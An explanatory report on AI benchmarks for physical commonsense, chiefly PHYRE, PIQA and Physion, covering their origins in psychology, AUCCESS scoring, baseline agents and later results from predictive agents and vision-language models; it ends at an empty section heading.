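# Physical commonsense benchmarks for AI: PHYRE, PIQA, Physion and what they measure

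## What is physical commonsense, and how can a machine be tested for it?

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge of objects, materials and their uses, together with the ability to predict what will happen to them. It lets a person notice that a glass is too close to the edge of a table, or use a saucepan lid as a tray. People learn most of it without being taught and rarely put it into words, so the most obvious parts may be missing from the text a machine learns from. AI researchers care about it because robots and driverless cars operate around things that roll, tip and break, and because a chatbot's advice on cooking or repairs has to reflect what a knife or a bucket can do.

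Researchers measure physical commonsense with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, so that they can compare different systems on equal terms. This report focuses on three. *PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) consists of puzzles that a program solves by adding balls to a simulated two-dimensional world. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) consists of written questions about household tasks, each with two possible answers. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests predictions of whether two objects will touch, based on the beginning of a video. The formats differ partly because "physical commonsense" covers several abilities.

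### Knowing, foreseeing and acting

Some physical commonsense is factual knowledge about objects and their uses. For example, PIQA includes a question about how to make an outdoor pillow. The choices are to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or to blow into a trash bag and tie that. Anyone who knows that a bag is soft and holds air, and that a can is rigid, can answer without picturing any motion.

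Predicting how a scene will unfold requires what psychologists call intuitive physics, the approximate, untaught sense of how objects move, fall, collide and support one another. People can tell at a glance whether a stack of dishes will topple or a branch will bear a child's weight, two examples from *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013). Forward prediction means computing or imagining later states of a scene from its earlier states.

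Choosing an action that brings about a result requires search as well as prediction. A child building a tower has to find a good spot for the next block among many bad ones, and being able to predict what will happen helps only if the child considers a good spot. Bakhtin and colleagues built PHYRE around this ability because much earlier work had covered only prediction, typically of whether a stack of blocks would fall.

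A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL, a model that takes pictures and text and answers in text, on 10,000 images of small block towers whose top block sat off-centre. One version learned to give the distance to move that block to steady the tower, and it reached the maximum score of 20 on new towers. It scored only 62% when asked whether such a tower was stable, where guessing gives 50%, although the answer depends on exactly the same sideways offset. Its score for moving the block was slightly below zero when the block started on the floor beside the tower. A version trained only to judge stability could partly do the other task, scoring about 12 out of 20 for moving the top block. The models in these experiments had at most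 32 billion parameters, so much larger systems may behave differently, but a pass on one kind of physical test is weak evidence about another.

Solving textbook physics problems is another separate ability. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) observed in *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* that a person doesn't use Newton's laws to decide whether a floor is too slippery to walk on. Exam problems state the masses and forces and require an exact answer about a few idealised bodies. Everyday scenes contain many objects, some partly hidden, and a rough answer is good enough if it comes quickly.

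AI systems already do extremely well on physics exams. In *P1-VL* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached gold-medal level on all 13 physics olympiad papers in the comparison, with an average slightly above that of the top human scorers. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) then reported that an agent built on Gemini solved every theory problem of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Yet the opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, from December 2025, described leading deep learning models as well short of people on intuitive physics benchmarks. These findings concern different models, and the video networks trained for the opinion paper cannot take an exam, so the findings do not show that one system excels at olympiads and fails at intuitive physics. They do mean that an olympiad medal cannot replace a test of physical commonsense.

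### Infants, apes and block towers

The tests come from psychology, where researchers infer infants' expectations from their reactions to possible and impossible events. Later researchers adapted this method for video models. Four-month-old infants, who have very little experience of the world, expect a box to fall if it loses contact with the platform under it. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* cites this result as a puzzle for any theory in which such knowledge comes from long practice. Before their first birthday, infants also expect hidden objects to continue existing and moving objects to follow continuous paths. However, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, described infants' knowledge as incomplete and inaccurate, with important development over the first years of life.

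The idea of a puzzle with a goal came from animal studies. Researchers have given physical puzzles to capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees, crows, finches and rooks; in one study, rooks dropped stones into water to bring a floating worm within reach. In another, four primate species learned to solve new puzzles but struggled to apply what they had learned to related ones. This suggested to Bakhtin and colleagues that the ability to apply knowledge to new problems may be what sets human physical reasoning apart, and they designed PHYRE to measure that ability.

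In the most influential human experiment, Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people each of 60 ten-block towers six times and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether the tower would fall. Reduced to yes or no, the ratings were correct 66% of the time. The correct answer was the outcome in a simulator, a program that computes how a physical scene changes over time.

They then compared the ratings with two versions of a computer model. The exact version ran the simulator once from the blocks' true positions. The noisy version ran it repeatedly and averaged the share of blocks that fell. In each run, it shifted the blocks at random by around a fifth of the length of their shorter side and added a force about as strong as a light tap. People's ratings correlated with the noisy version at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, and with the exact version at only 0.64. One tower was stable,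 but so delicately balanced that almost any small change would have toppled it. Both people's ratings and the noisy version's results wrongly placed it among the least stable towers.

Battaglia and colleagues concluded that people run a handful of rough simulations in their heads, though others have fitted stability judgments using simple geometric features and no simulation, as in *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability* (Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco, 2024). Whoever is right, the 66% matters for every later benchmark, because a sensible answer can be marked wrong when a scene is close to a tipping point. Test designers have to decide what to do with such scenes. *When it all falls down* used only towers on which most pilot observers had agreed with the simulator. Physion includes some scenes that reliably fool people, which is partly why its human score is well below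 100%.

In 2016, Lerer, Gross and Fergus trained neural networks to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall. They simulated 180,000 towers of two to four blocks, reserved 12,288 for testing, and trained on the rest. Their best network predicted correctly for 89.1% of the reserved towers and 66.7% of 493 real towers, which the team had stacked from painted wooden cubes and photographed. Ten people did about as well as the network on the real towers and clearly worse on the simulated ones.

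### Reading a score

The training set is the material from which a system learns. The test set is the material that researchers hold back to examine it, which in that experiment was 12,288 towers. Chance level is the score that guessing would earn. Half the towers fell, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the 67% result is only 17 percentage points above chance.

Generalisation is success on cases that differ from the training material, such as photographs of real wooden cubes for a network trained on computer graphics. The network's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points between the graphics and the photographs. Some of that drop came from small flaws in the real cubes, which made the outcomes less predictable. People's judgments were also less accurate for the real towers.

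A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018) constructed an example with block towers in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*. A tower stands if, at every joint, the centre of mass of everything above rests over the area of contact. A simpler check is whether each block, taken alone, would sit safely on the one beneath it. The two checks often agree, but the weight on top of a block can hold it in place even if it hangs out too far, and small offsets that are each safe alone can add up until the tower falls. Fuchs and colleagues trained a network only on towers where the checks agreed. On towers where they disagreed, its accuracy was 66%, and its error rate was thirteen times as high as on towers where they agreed. A test using only towers where the checks agreed would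 not have revealed this weakness.

That hypothetical test would have had poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It would have been called a balance test, but a system could have scored well just by noticing overhanging blocks. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about current video benchmarks in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. They warn that a system can answer many questions about videos from the wording of the question or from a single frame, so overall accuracy does not show whether it used the motion.

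### Two kinds of model

Qwen3-VL, the model from the tower-moving experiment, is a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In the usual design, an encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into a form that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model generates the answer. The language model can take only a limited amount of input, so designers sample frames and compress them. Wu and colleagues note that strong compression can drop brief events and small objects. This is a problem for questions such as whether a ball clipped the rim of a cup.

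A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. Some world models only continue what they have observed. Others take a planned series of actions at the start, or accept new commands during the prediction, as a video game does. The prediction may be a video or a set of internal features that people can't watch. A world model does a similar job to a simulator, but it learns regularities from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote, and it may learn wrong ones. It also may not produce any words, so a tester who wants a yes-or-no answer needs a way to extract one.

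### One ball and one cup in three formats

Suppose that a ball is rolling across a table towards a cup lying on its side.

In PHYRE's format, the system sees a flat, coloured drawing of the scene and has to get the ball into the cup. It may add one more ball, choosing its position and size, perhaps to give the rolling ball a push or to block its way past the cup. Then the simulator runs and the system can only wait. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the system may try again, up to 100 times. (PHYRE's actual goals are all of one type, that two objects touch for at least three seconds, so a puzzle designer would have to express "in the cup" as lasting contact with something at the bottom of it.)

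PIQA describes the situation in words. The goal might be "catch a rolling ball with a cup", and the system must choose between laying the cup on its side with its mouth towards the ball and laying it with its base towards the ball. As in roughly 60% of PIQA's items, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. The item doesn't give the ball's speed or angle, and the system doesn't need them. It may have been trained on enough craft instructions to choose correctly even if it cannot predict the ball's path.

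In Physion, the system watches 1.5 seconds of video of a three-dimensional scene, with the ball in red and the cup in yellow, and predicts whether they will touch before everything comes to rest. The answer depends on speed and angle, not on what a cup is for. Bear and colleagues built their scenes from simple toy-like objects so that knowing how household objects are usually arranged, such as cups on tables, would not help.

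The three benchmarks do not share a scoring scale. PIQA and Physion measure the share of correct answers on two-option questions, so guessing earns about 50%. PHYRE uses AUCCESS, a weighted average of the share of puzzles solved that gives more credit for solving them in fewer attempts. Its chance baseline is the score of a program that places balls at random. The human scores were also calculated differently. PIQA's comes from a majority vote among annotators who had passed a qualifying test, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Physion's is the average accuracy of individual participants on scenes whose outcomes were sometimes hard to predict better than chance. A machine that scores 80% is therefore well below the human score on PIQA but above it on Physion.

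| | PHYRE | PIQA | Physion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Input | Coloured image of a 2D scene; the colours encode the goal | A goal and two solutions, in English | First 1.5 seconds of a video of a 3D scene, with two objects marked |
| Output | Position and size of one ball (PHYRE-B) or two balls (PHYRE-2B) | Choice of the better solution | Whether the marked objects will touch |
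| Scoring | AUCCESS, 0 to 100, over at most 100 attempts per puzzle | Accuracy | Accuracy, plus similarity to human answers |
| Chance level | Random placement: about 13 to 14 with one ball, 3 to 4 with two | 50% | 50% |
| Human reference | None in the original paper | 94.9% (majority vote) | 71% (average participant) |

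## How does PHYRE work, and what does its score reward?

Of the three benchmarks, only PHYRE requires a system to act. Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research took the idea from popular physics-puzzle games.

### One puzzle from start to finish

*Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (Girdhar, Gustafson et al., 2020) shows three attempts at a puzzle in which a green ball sits on a platform and must end up touching a blue object. In the first attempt, the player's red ball is too small to knock the green ball off the platform. In the second, a larger red ball knocks it off and solves the puzzle. The third attempt fails because the red ball is placed slightly farther to the left.

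The puzzle takes place in a two-dimensional box with constant gravity and a little friction. The box contains only rigid balls, bars, standing sticks and jars. Some bodies stay fixed, while others fall and collide. Nothing is random, so the same ball in the same place always produces the same result. The goal is always three seconds of contact between two particular bodies, so a passing bounce does not count.

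In PHYRE-B, the one-ball tier, the player chooses the ball's horizontal position, vertical position and radius. A larger radius also makes the ball heavier. PHYRE-2B requires two balls, so the player chooses six numbers. The simulator rejects a ball that overlaps another body or sticks out of the box, and a rejected placement does not count as an attempt.

The simulation then runs until the two bodies meet the goal or time runs out. Afterwards the player learns whether the attempt succeeded and can look at images of the simulation.

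PHYRE's results are easier to interpret because each attempt allows only one action, and the outcome follows directly from it. In a game with thousands of moves, a program also has to work out which moves contributed to a win, and when it fails, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause is that difficulty or a poor grasp of physics.

### What the system sees

The system receives the scene as a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each in one of seven colours. The green body has to touch a target body, which is blue if it can move and purple if it is fixed. Other bodies are grey if they can move and black if they are fixed. The balls that the player adds are red, and the seventh colour is the background. Every goal is a contact between the green body and its target, so the colours are enough to specify it and the system needs no language.

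Bakhtin and colleagues withheld the exact positions, angles, masses and velocities that the simulator uses, because a person looking at a scene can't perceive them directly either. An agent can still infer a ball's mass from its size, so no puzzle depends on discovering that one of two identical-looking balls is heavier. Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, found the same simplification in many of the 16 benchmarks they surveyed.

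They also considered simplicity PHYRE's main contribution. The pictures are easy to process and the player acts only once, so a poor score is hard to blame on weak vision or poor language skills. This simplicity also limits the range of physics PHYRE covers. Melnik and colleagues list only collision and falling as PHYRE's concepts, and its rigid, flat world has no cloth, water or depth.

### Tiers, templates and splits

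Each tier contains 25 task templates. A template is a puzzle design with a fixed goal, from which PHYRE generates 100 variants by changing the size, position and angle of the bodies, for 2,500 puzzles per tier and 5,000 in all. The variants share a strategy, such as knocking a ball off a ledge, but each needs its own placement. Bakhtin and colleagues tried to avoid templates with a "master solution", a single placement that solves nearly every variant. They tested a million random placements on each template and counted how many variants each placement solved. They accepted that some variants would share solutions.

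Bakhtin and colleagues also had to deal with scenes close to a tipping point, which had caused trouble in the block-tower experiments. They required every PHYRE puzzle to have at least one stable solution, meaning a placement that still works after a shift of half a grid cell in any of eight directions. To check this, they sampled random placements and applied a statistical test. A one-ball puzzle passed if stable solutions appeared to make up more than one in 100,000 placements, and a two-ball puzzle if they appeared to make up more than one in a million. A slightly misplaced ball can still fail under this rule, as the example with the platform shows.

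PHYRE-2B is the harder tier, although one sentence in the 2019 paper identifies PHYRE-B as harder. The reason given there is that the harder tier has more numbers to choose, which is true only of PHYRE-2B, so the names are evidently swapped. The puzzle design and test results confirm that PHYRE-2B is harder. Bakhtin and colleagues designed the one-ball puzzles so that random guessing would solve them within 10,000 attempts on average, and allowed up to 100,000 for the two-ball puzzles. They also required that fewer than half of the variants in any two-ball template have a one-ball solution. Every agent they trained for both tiers scored lower on the two-ball puzzles when tested across templates.

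PHYRE has two test settings. In the within-template setting, an agent trains on some variants of every design and is tested on others. In the cross-template setting, it is tested only on designs that were absent from training, so success requires knowledge that carries over from one kind of problem to another.

PHYRE divides its puzzles into training, validation and test sets in ten fixed ways, called folds, so that everyone tests on the same divisions. Researchers adjust their agents' settings on the validation set and report the average test score over the ten folds. In the cross-template setting, scores vary greatly between folds. *Causal-PIK* (Parés-Morlans, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 20 of the 25 one-ball templates in each fold, which leaves five for testing, so a couple of hard templates can lower a fold's score. Depending on the fold, the best-known 2019 agent scored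 from 19 to 46 across templates, but from 76 to 80 within templates. A difference of a few points between two cross-template averages therefore means little unless one agent also scores higher on most of the folds.

### Working out AUCCESS

PHYRE scores an agent with AUCCESS, short for the area under the success curve, which plots the percentage of puzzles solved against the number of attempts, up to 100. This rewards an agent more for solving a puzzle on its first attempt than on its ninety-ninth, whereas counting solved puzzles would treat the two as equal. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to reward efficiency because a robot in the real world can't make millions of mistakes before it finds the right action.

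Let sₖ be the percentage of puzzles that the agent has solved by attempt k. AUCCESS is the weighted average of s₁ to s₁₀₀:

AUCCESS = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀), where wₖ = log(k + 1) − log(k)

The weights shrink as k grows, so early attempts count most. They sum to log 101. The first is log 2 − log 1, the second is log 3 − log 2, and so on, so adding them cancels everything except log 101 − log 1.

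This gives the credit for a single puzzle. Suppose that the agent first solves it at attempt n. The puzzle counts as unsolved before n and as solved from n onwards, so it collects the weights from n to 100, which add up to log 101 − log n. Dividing by log 101 gives a credit of 1 − ln n / ln 101. (Any base of logarithm gives the same answer.)

| First solved at attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Never |
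|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0 |

The agent's AUCCESS is its average credit multiplied by 100. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduces credit by 0.15, so an agent loses as much credit by needing two attempts instead of one as by needing 100 instead of 50.

Because PHYRE's score is an average, agents that behave very differently can get the same score. An agent that solves every puzzle on its tenth attempt scores 50, and so does one that solves half of the puzzles on its first attempt and never solves the rest. Bakhtin and colleagues also reported the percentage of puzzles solved within ten attempts, which would be 100% for the first agent and 50% for the second.

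An agent scores below 50 if the geometric mean of its attempts per puzzle is more than ten, counting an unsolved puzzle as 101 attempts. Melnik and colleagues state this rule for the "average" number of attempts, but it does not hold for the ordinary mean. For example, an agent that solves three-quarters of the puzzles on the first attempt and the rest on attempt 100 needs about 26 attempts on average but scores 75.

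AUCCESS depends only on an agent's attempts at test puzzles, not on how much training or computation it used. Agents can use the simulator without limit during training, so one that solves test puzzles in a few attempts may have already trained on millions of simulated balls.

### The 2019 agents

Bakhtin and colleagues tested five agents as baselines for later research. The random agent places balls anywhere. The other four choose from the same list of 10,000 placements, but each orders the list differently.

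The memory agent tries all 10,000 placements on the training puzzles and ranks them by how many puzzles each one solves. At test time it tries placements in that order, without using the puzzle's image. In the within-template setting, it also receives each puzzle's template and keeps a separate ranking for each template.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates an action's reward, here the chance that a given ball will solve a puzzle. One part of the network processes the picture of the puzzle, another processes the ball's position and size, and the network combines the two into one estimate. It learned from the results of 100,000 placements on each training puzzle, in batches with equal numbers of successes and failures. On a test puzzle, it rates the 10,000 listed placements and tries the highest-rated first.

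The last two agents are versions of the memory agent and the DQN that keep learning during the test, updating after each puzzle based on their latest successes and failures.

| AUCCESS in 2019 | PHYRE-B, within templates | PHYRE-B, across templates | PHYRE-2B, within templates | PHYRE-2B, across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Memory | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
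| Memory, learning during the test | – | 22.8 | – | 4.9 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| DQN, learning during the test | – | 56.2 | – | 39.6 |

(The dashes mark the setting in which learning during the test brought no benefit.)

The main result is the DQN's drop from 77.6 on familiar designs to 36.8 on new ones. It solved 81% of one-ball puzzles within ten attempts on familiar designs, but only 35% on new ones. Its performance on familiar designs is also weaker evidence of physical reasoning than it looks, because the network never predicts any motion. It estimates the chance of success directly from the picture and the ball. An agent can evidently do well within templates by learning which placements tend to work in which layouts, without computing what happens after the ball lands.

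The 56.2 for the DQN that learned during the test partly reflects practice on the test's own designs. The test set contains many variants of each new design, so after the first few the design is no longer new to the agent. The researchers also let it learn from up to 100 attempts per puzzle, even when measuring its success within, say, five, because rerunning the test for each limit would have taken too much computing. The improvement is still real, since this version beat the ordinary DQN on all ten folds. Melnik and colleagues call the ordinary DQN slightly worse and report that most later publications compare themselves with it. Across templates, it is 19 points worse, so an agent can beat "the DQN baseline" and still fall well short of the best result from 2019.

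In the table, the memory agent's within-template score of 2.4 on one-ball puzzles is strange. It is far below random guessing, even though the agent knew which template it faced. Placements that solved many training variants should do at least as well as random ones on the remaining variants. The paper does not explain the score, which is a poor basis for any conclusion about memorisation.

The agents also made little use of PHYRE's feedback. None used the images of a failed attempt, so none could adjust the next placement when a ball landed just short. Bakhtin and colleagues gave this as one reason the agents were inefficient. Another is that the DQN doesn't account for how similar two placements are, so it may try several near-copies of a ball that has already failed. Giving it more placements to choose from helped only up to a point, and sometimes lowered its score. PPO and A2C, two standard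 methods of learning by trial and error, did no better than random placement because their training was unstable.

Parés-Morlans and colleagues count about 2.56 million possible placements for one ball and argue that choosing from the short list of 10,000 makes the problem dramatically easier. But a random list does not raise the share of placements that work. It mainly spreads the candidates out, which keeps an agent like the DQN from wasting attempts on nearly identical placements. Scores from agents with different lists are not strictly comparable, and some later agents chose from only 1,000 placements.

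### People on the same puzzles

Bakhtin and colleagues described PHYRE's puzzles as relatively easy for humans when they announced the benchmark in 2019, but their paper gave no human score. Parés-Morlans and colleagues later recruited 50 people online and gave each person one variant of each of the 25 one-ball templates. After exploring a playground that showed how the objects behaved and solving one practice puzzle, participants had ten attempts at each test puzzle and spent an average of 1.7 minutes on each puzzle. Their AUCCESS was 36.6, and they found the puzzles challenging.

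That score is close to the DQN's 36.8 across templates, but the two are on different scales. With a limit of ten attempts, the weights cover only attempts 1 to 10 and add up to log 11. A puzzle first solved on attempt 10 then earns 0.04, compared with 0.50 under a limit of 100. Parés-Morlans and colleagues' agent scored 41.6 with 100 attempts and 24.8 with ten.

We can still estimate a range for the human score on the usual 100-attempt scale. If the participants had solved nothing more after attempt 10, their score would have been at least 36.6, because they had solved at least 36.6% of the puzzles by then. If they had solved all the remaining puzzles on attempt 11, it would have been about 67. People with a few minutes of practice were therefore at least about as good as the 2019 DQN on unfamiliar designs, and possibly better than the version that learned during the test. Still, calling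 the task "relatively easy" seems too strong, because people often needed several attempts.

### The rule against built-in simulators

Bakhtin and colleagues foresaw that an agent could get a nearly perfect score without learning any physics. A programmer could put a copy of PHYRE's simulator inside the agent, which would test thousands of balls internally and submit only one that worked. The search would be quick, since random guessing solves a one-ball puzzle in at most 10,000 attempts on average, and AUCCESS would count only the submitted attempt. They wrote that this would violate the spirit of the benchmark and asked researchers not to do it. They also discouraged hand-written rules specific to PHYRE, even in agents that combine many such rules with learning.

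Girdhar and colleagues built agents in two parts, one to predict how a scene would unfold and one to judge from the prediction whether the puzzle was solved. To test the value of perfect prediction, they used PHYRE's own simulator for the first part. Given about ten seconds of simulated motion, the agents were almost perfect within templates. The remaining errors came from the second part, which had to learn to recognise lasting contact and did this less well on new templates.

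The software doesn't enforce the request. PHYRE runs on a physics engine called Box2D, and its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, names the engine and advertises PHYRE as a way to use it directly. The benchmark hides the details of the simulation from agents, but a researcher can still call the engine. Readers of a PHYRE score therefore have to check whether the agent used the engine directly.

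The request also makes clear that PHYRE is meant to measure the ability to learn how objects behave and then use that knowledge efficiently on new problems. Solving the puzzles is only evidence of that ability. Bakhtin and colleagues objected to programmers supplying the physics, but not to forward prediction. They recommended that agents learn a model that imitates the simulator, though they expected an exact imitation to be difficult.

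In the same year as PHYRE, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) created a similar game, Virtual Tools, for *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*. The player places one of three objects to get a red object into a green area. They made the opposite choice from PHYRE and gave their model a physics engine, with random noise in the collisions. The model simulated each candidate action four times, tried the first one that looked good enough, and used both simulated and real results to choose the next candidates. It averaged 4.2 attempts per level, compared with 4.5 for people. Allen and colleagues were trying to explain how adults who already understand physics find solutions so quickly, so it made sense to build the physics in. The same design would defeat PHYRE's purpose, because the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent can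 learn physics.

PHYRE's restriction is a request aimed mainly at exact copies of its simulator and at rules that would be useless outside the benchmark. One could object that it also excludes the most human-like approach. If people run rough simulations in their heads, as Battaglia and colleagues concluded from their tower experiment, an agent with a built-in simulator resembles a person more closely than the DQN does. But people's simulations are approximate and not specific to PHYRE, so they are not what the request mainly targets.

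Agents that use noisy simulators fall in between. The agent of Parés-Morlans and colleagues learns from training puzzles to predict a ball's first effects, but it also uses a noisy physics engine, an idea taken from Virtual Tools. It begins each puzzle with nine noisy simulated runs, which do not count as attempts, and before every real attempt it simulates its five most promising candidates. The noise prevents it from looking up the answer, but part of its physics still comes from programmers. The 2019 request also does not address an agent that writes its own simulator, whose physics would be neither built in by a programmer nor learned from PHYRE's training puzzles.

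## How well do AI systems solve physics puzzles they can act on?

After 2019, most researchers who worked on PHYRE followed Bakhtin and colleagues' advice to give their agents a learned model of how a scene unfolds. The best agents soon scored about 85 out of 100 on familiar puzzle designs, but only a little over 40 on new ones. In a large mid-2025 comparison of general vision-language models without special training, the best one solved 23% of PHYRE's one-ball puzzles within ten attempts.

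### Agents that predict the motion

Girdhar and colleagues built two-part agents in 2020. The best one predicted the next ten seconds of a puzzle as images, one per second, and judged from them whether the ball would solve the puzzle. It rated 1,000 random placements and tried the highest-rated first. Its AUCCESS was 80.0 within templates and 40.3 across templates. The 2019 DQN, which does not predict motion, scored 77.6 and 36.8.

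A fairer comparison is with the same agent without prediction, judging from the opening picture alone. It scored 76.7 within templates and 40.7 across them, so prediction added about three points on familiar templates and nothing on new ones. Prediction helped most on templates with many objects.

More accurate predictions did not lead to higher scores. Networks that tracked each object separately predicted the moving objects' positions correctly more often than the network that drew whole frames, yet the frame-drawing network solved more puzzles. Girdhar and colleagues suggest that contact between two bodies is easier to detect in a picture than in a list of positions, sizes and angles. Small errors can also cause failure in PHYRE, because predicted motion could look realistic and still be wrong about the one collision that mattered.

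Qi, Wang and colleagues (2020) did better in *Learning Long-term Visual Dynamics with Region Proposal Interaction Networks* by predicting how each object moves. Their network, RPIN, takes the image and a box around each moving object. It extracts features from each box, including information about the surroundings, and computes how the objects affect one another. It uses this to predict each object's next position and outline, then repeats the step to predict later ones. A classifier then uses the predicted objects to estimate whether the ball will solve the puzzle.

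RPIN scored 85.2 within templates and 42.2 across them, a drop of about half. Its predictions also got worse on new templates, but not dramatically, with an average squared error in position about 50% higher than on familiar ones.

RPIN needs someone to supply the boxes, but *SlotFormer* (2022) does not. Its first stage learns from unlabelled video to divide a picture into "slots", each a list of numbers describing one object. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts how the slots will change. The agent scored 82.0 within templates, compared with 80.7 when it judged from the first frame alone. The 1.3-point gain is about as large as the variation between PHYRE's ten test divisions, or folds. *SlotFormer* includes no cross-template test.

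### Does prediction help at all?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, trained an ordinary image classifier on pictures of puzzles with the red ball already in place, labelled only by whether the ball solved the puzzle. The classifier never computed any motion. It scored 84.2 within templates and 56.3 across them, compared with 85.5 and 50.9 for RPIN. Two other image classifiers did about as well.

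The cross-template figures are hard to compare across papers. Li and colleagues list RPIN almost nine points above the average that Qi and colleagues reported, and Girdhar and colleagues' agent twelve points above its original average. Averaging over different folds could explain these gaps, since some folds are much easier than others. The classifier's lead over RPIN within Li and colleagues' comparison is informative, but its score of 56.3 does not show a 14-point advance on the 42.2 from 2020.

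| AUCCESS on one-ball puzzles | Predicts motion? | Within templates | Across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2019 | No | 77.6 | 36.8 |
| Girdhar and colleagues, opening picture only | No | 76.7 | 40.7 |
| Girdhar and colleagues, full agent | Yes | 80.0 | 40.3 |
| RPIN, as reported by Qi and colleagues | Yes | 85.2 | 42.2 |
| *SlotFormer*, first frame only | No | 80.7 | – |
| *SlotFormer*, full agent | Yes | 82.0 | – |
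| RPIN, as listed by Li and colleagues | Yes | 85.5 | 50.9 |
| Image classifier of Li and colleagues | No | 84.2 | 56.3 |

Li and colleagues then checked whether correct predictions would have helped. They gave a video classifier real frames from PHYRE's simulator, one second apart. With only the opening frame, it scored 73.5 within templates and 46.0 across them. Four frames raised this to 86.8 and 73.8, and eight frames to about 95 in both settings. (Eight seconds of real motion may already include the winning contact, so part of the task had become recognising a success on screen.)

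When a learned predictor supplied the later frames, the benefit disappeared. Li and colleagues first trained the predictor and the classifier together. The pair scored 75.2 and 46.4, about the same as the classifier with one frame, and the predicted frames showed hardly any motion. Training the predictor on its own made its frames much more accurate, but the scores fell to 64.9 and 44.3, probably because the classifier now relied on predictions that still contained too many errors. Knowing what will happen clearly helps an agent solve PHYRE, but the predictors of 2020 to 2022 were not accurate enough to provide that knowledge, especially on new designs.

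### Why the gap matters more than the peak

The new designs are not inherently harder. Random placement scores 13.7 within templates and 13.0 across them, and the classifier that saw eight real frames did equally well in both settings. The trained agents' drop of around 40 points must therefore come from what they learned, or failed to learn, during training.

Like the DQN before it, the image classifier did well within templates without predicting any motion, so a rise from 78 to 85 could simply mean that agents had become better at matching placements to layouts. Only the cross-template score measures whether that knowledge carries over to new designs, which is what PHYRE was built to test. Progress there was much slower than the peak score suggests. On the standard ten folds, the cross-template score rose from 36.8 in 2019 to 42.2 for RPIN, with a standard deviation of seven to ten points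 between folds.

Even a cross-template score measures more than physical understanding. Li and colleagues suspect that their classifier learned general rules of thumb, such as placing the red ball near something that will move. Such rules are real knowledge and they transfer, but an agent can have them without being able to predict where anything will land.

### General models on the same puzzles

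*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on six physics games, including PHYRE. The paper gives the number of models as 17, but its results list 16 and a player that acts at random. None of the models were trained on the games for the test.

Such models cannot reliably give exact coordinates, so Xu and colleagues simplified the actions. For PHYRE, they laid a five-by-five grid over the picture and had the model choose a cell and one of five ball sizes, for 125 choices in all. After a failed attempt, the model received its previous choices and a picture of what had happened. It had ten attempts at each of 1,000 one-ball puzzles.

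No model solved more than 3.4% of the puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 1.1% for the random player. After ten attempts, OpenAI's o3 had solved 23.1%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 16.4%, and the random player 7.6%. Three commercial models, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Claude 4.0 Opus and o4-mini, finished below the random player under the standard prompt.

Xu and colleagues also tried a prompt that required each model to predict the outcome before acting. Twelve of the 16 models did worse with it on PHYRE, including o3, which fell to 21.4%. The two Claude 4.0 models improved, Sonnet from 2.5% to 12.9% and Opus from 7.2% to 13.3%. Asking general models for a prediction, like adding a predictor to the trained agents, did not reliably improve performance.

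| Share of tasks solved in *DeepPHY* | Random player | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, ten attempts | 7.6% | 23.1% (o3) | – |
| I-PHYRE, ten attempts | 62.5% | 81.7% (o3) | – |
| Kinetix | 21.4% | 27.5% (o3) | – |
| Billiards, 15 shots | 48.0% | 100% (GPT-4o-mini) | 100% |
| Angry Birds | 17.6% | 41.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4% | 26.1% (Claude 4.0 Opus) | 41.4% |

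These scores are from models of mid-2025 and earlier. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the table is a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do. The human scores are also rough, because they come from two of the researchers for billiards and Angry Birds, and from five crowdworkers for Cut the Rope.

Some failures also occur because the model misreads the image. In Cut the Rope, the player frees a sweet from its ropes so that it reaches a small monster. Shown a level with four ropes, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted three, and o3 counted four but misdescribed where they led. Xu and colleagues numbered the objects in several of the games to reduce this problem. PHYRE's plain shapes make such errors less likely, but a model that misreads a picture will still place the ball badly, even if its physical reasoning is sound.

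### Why 23% cannot stand beside AUCCESS

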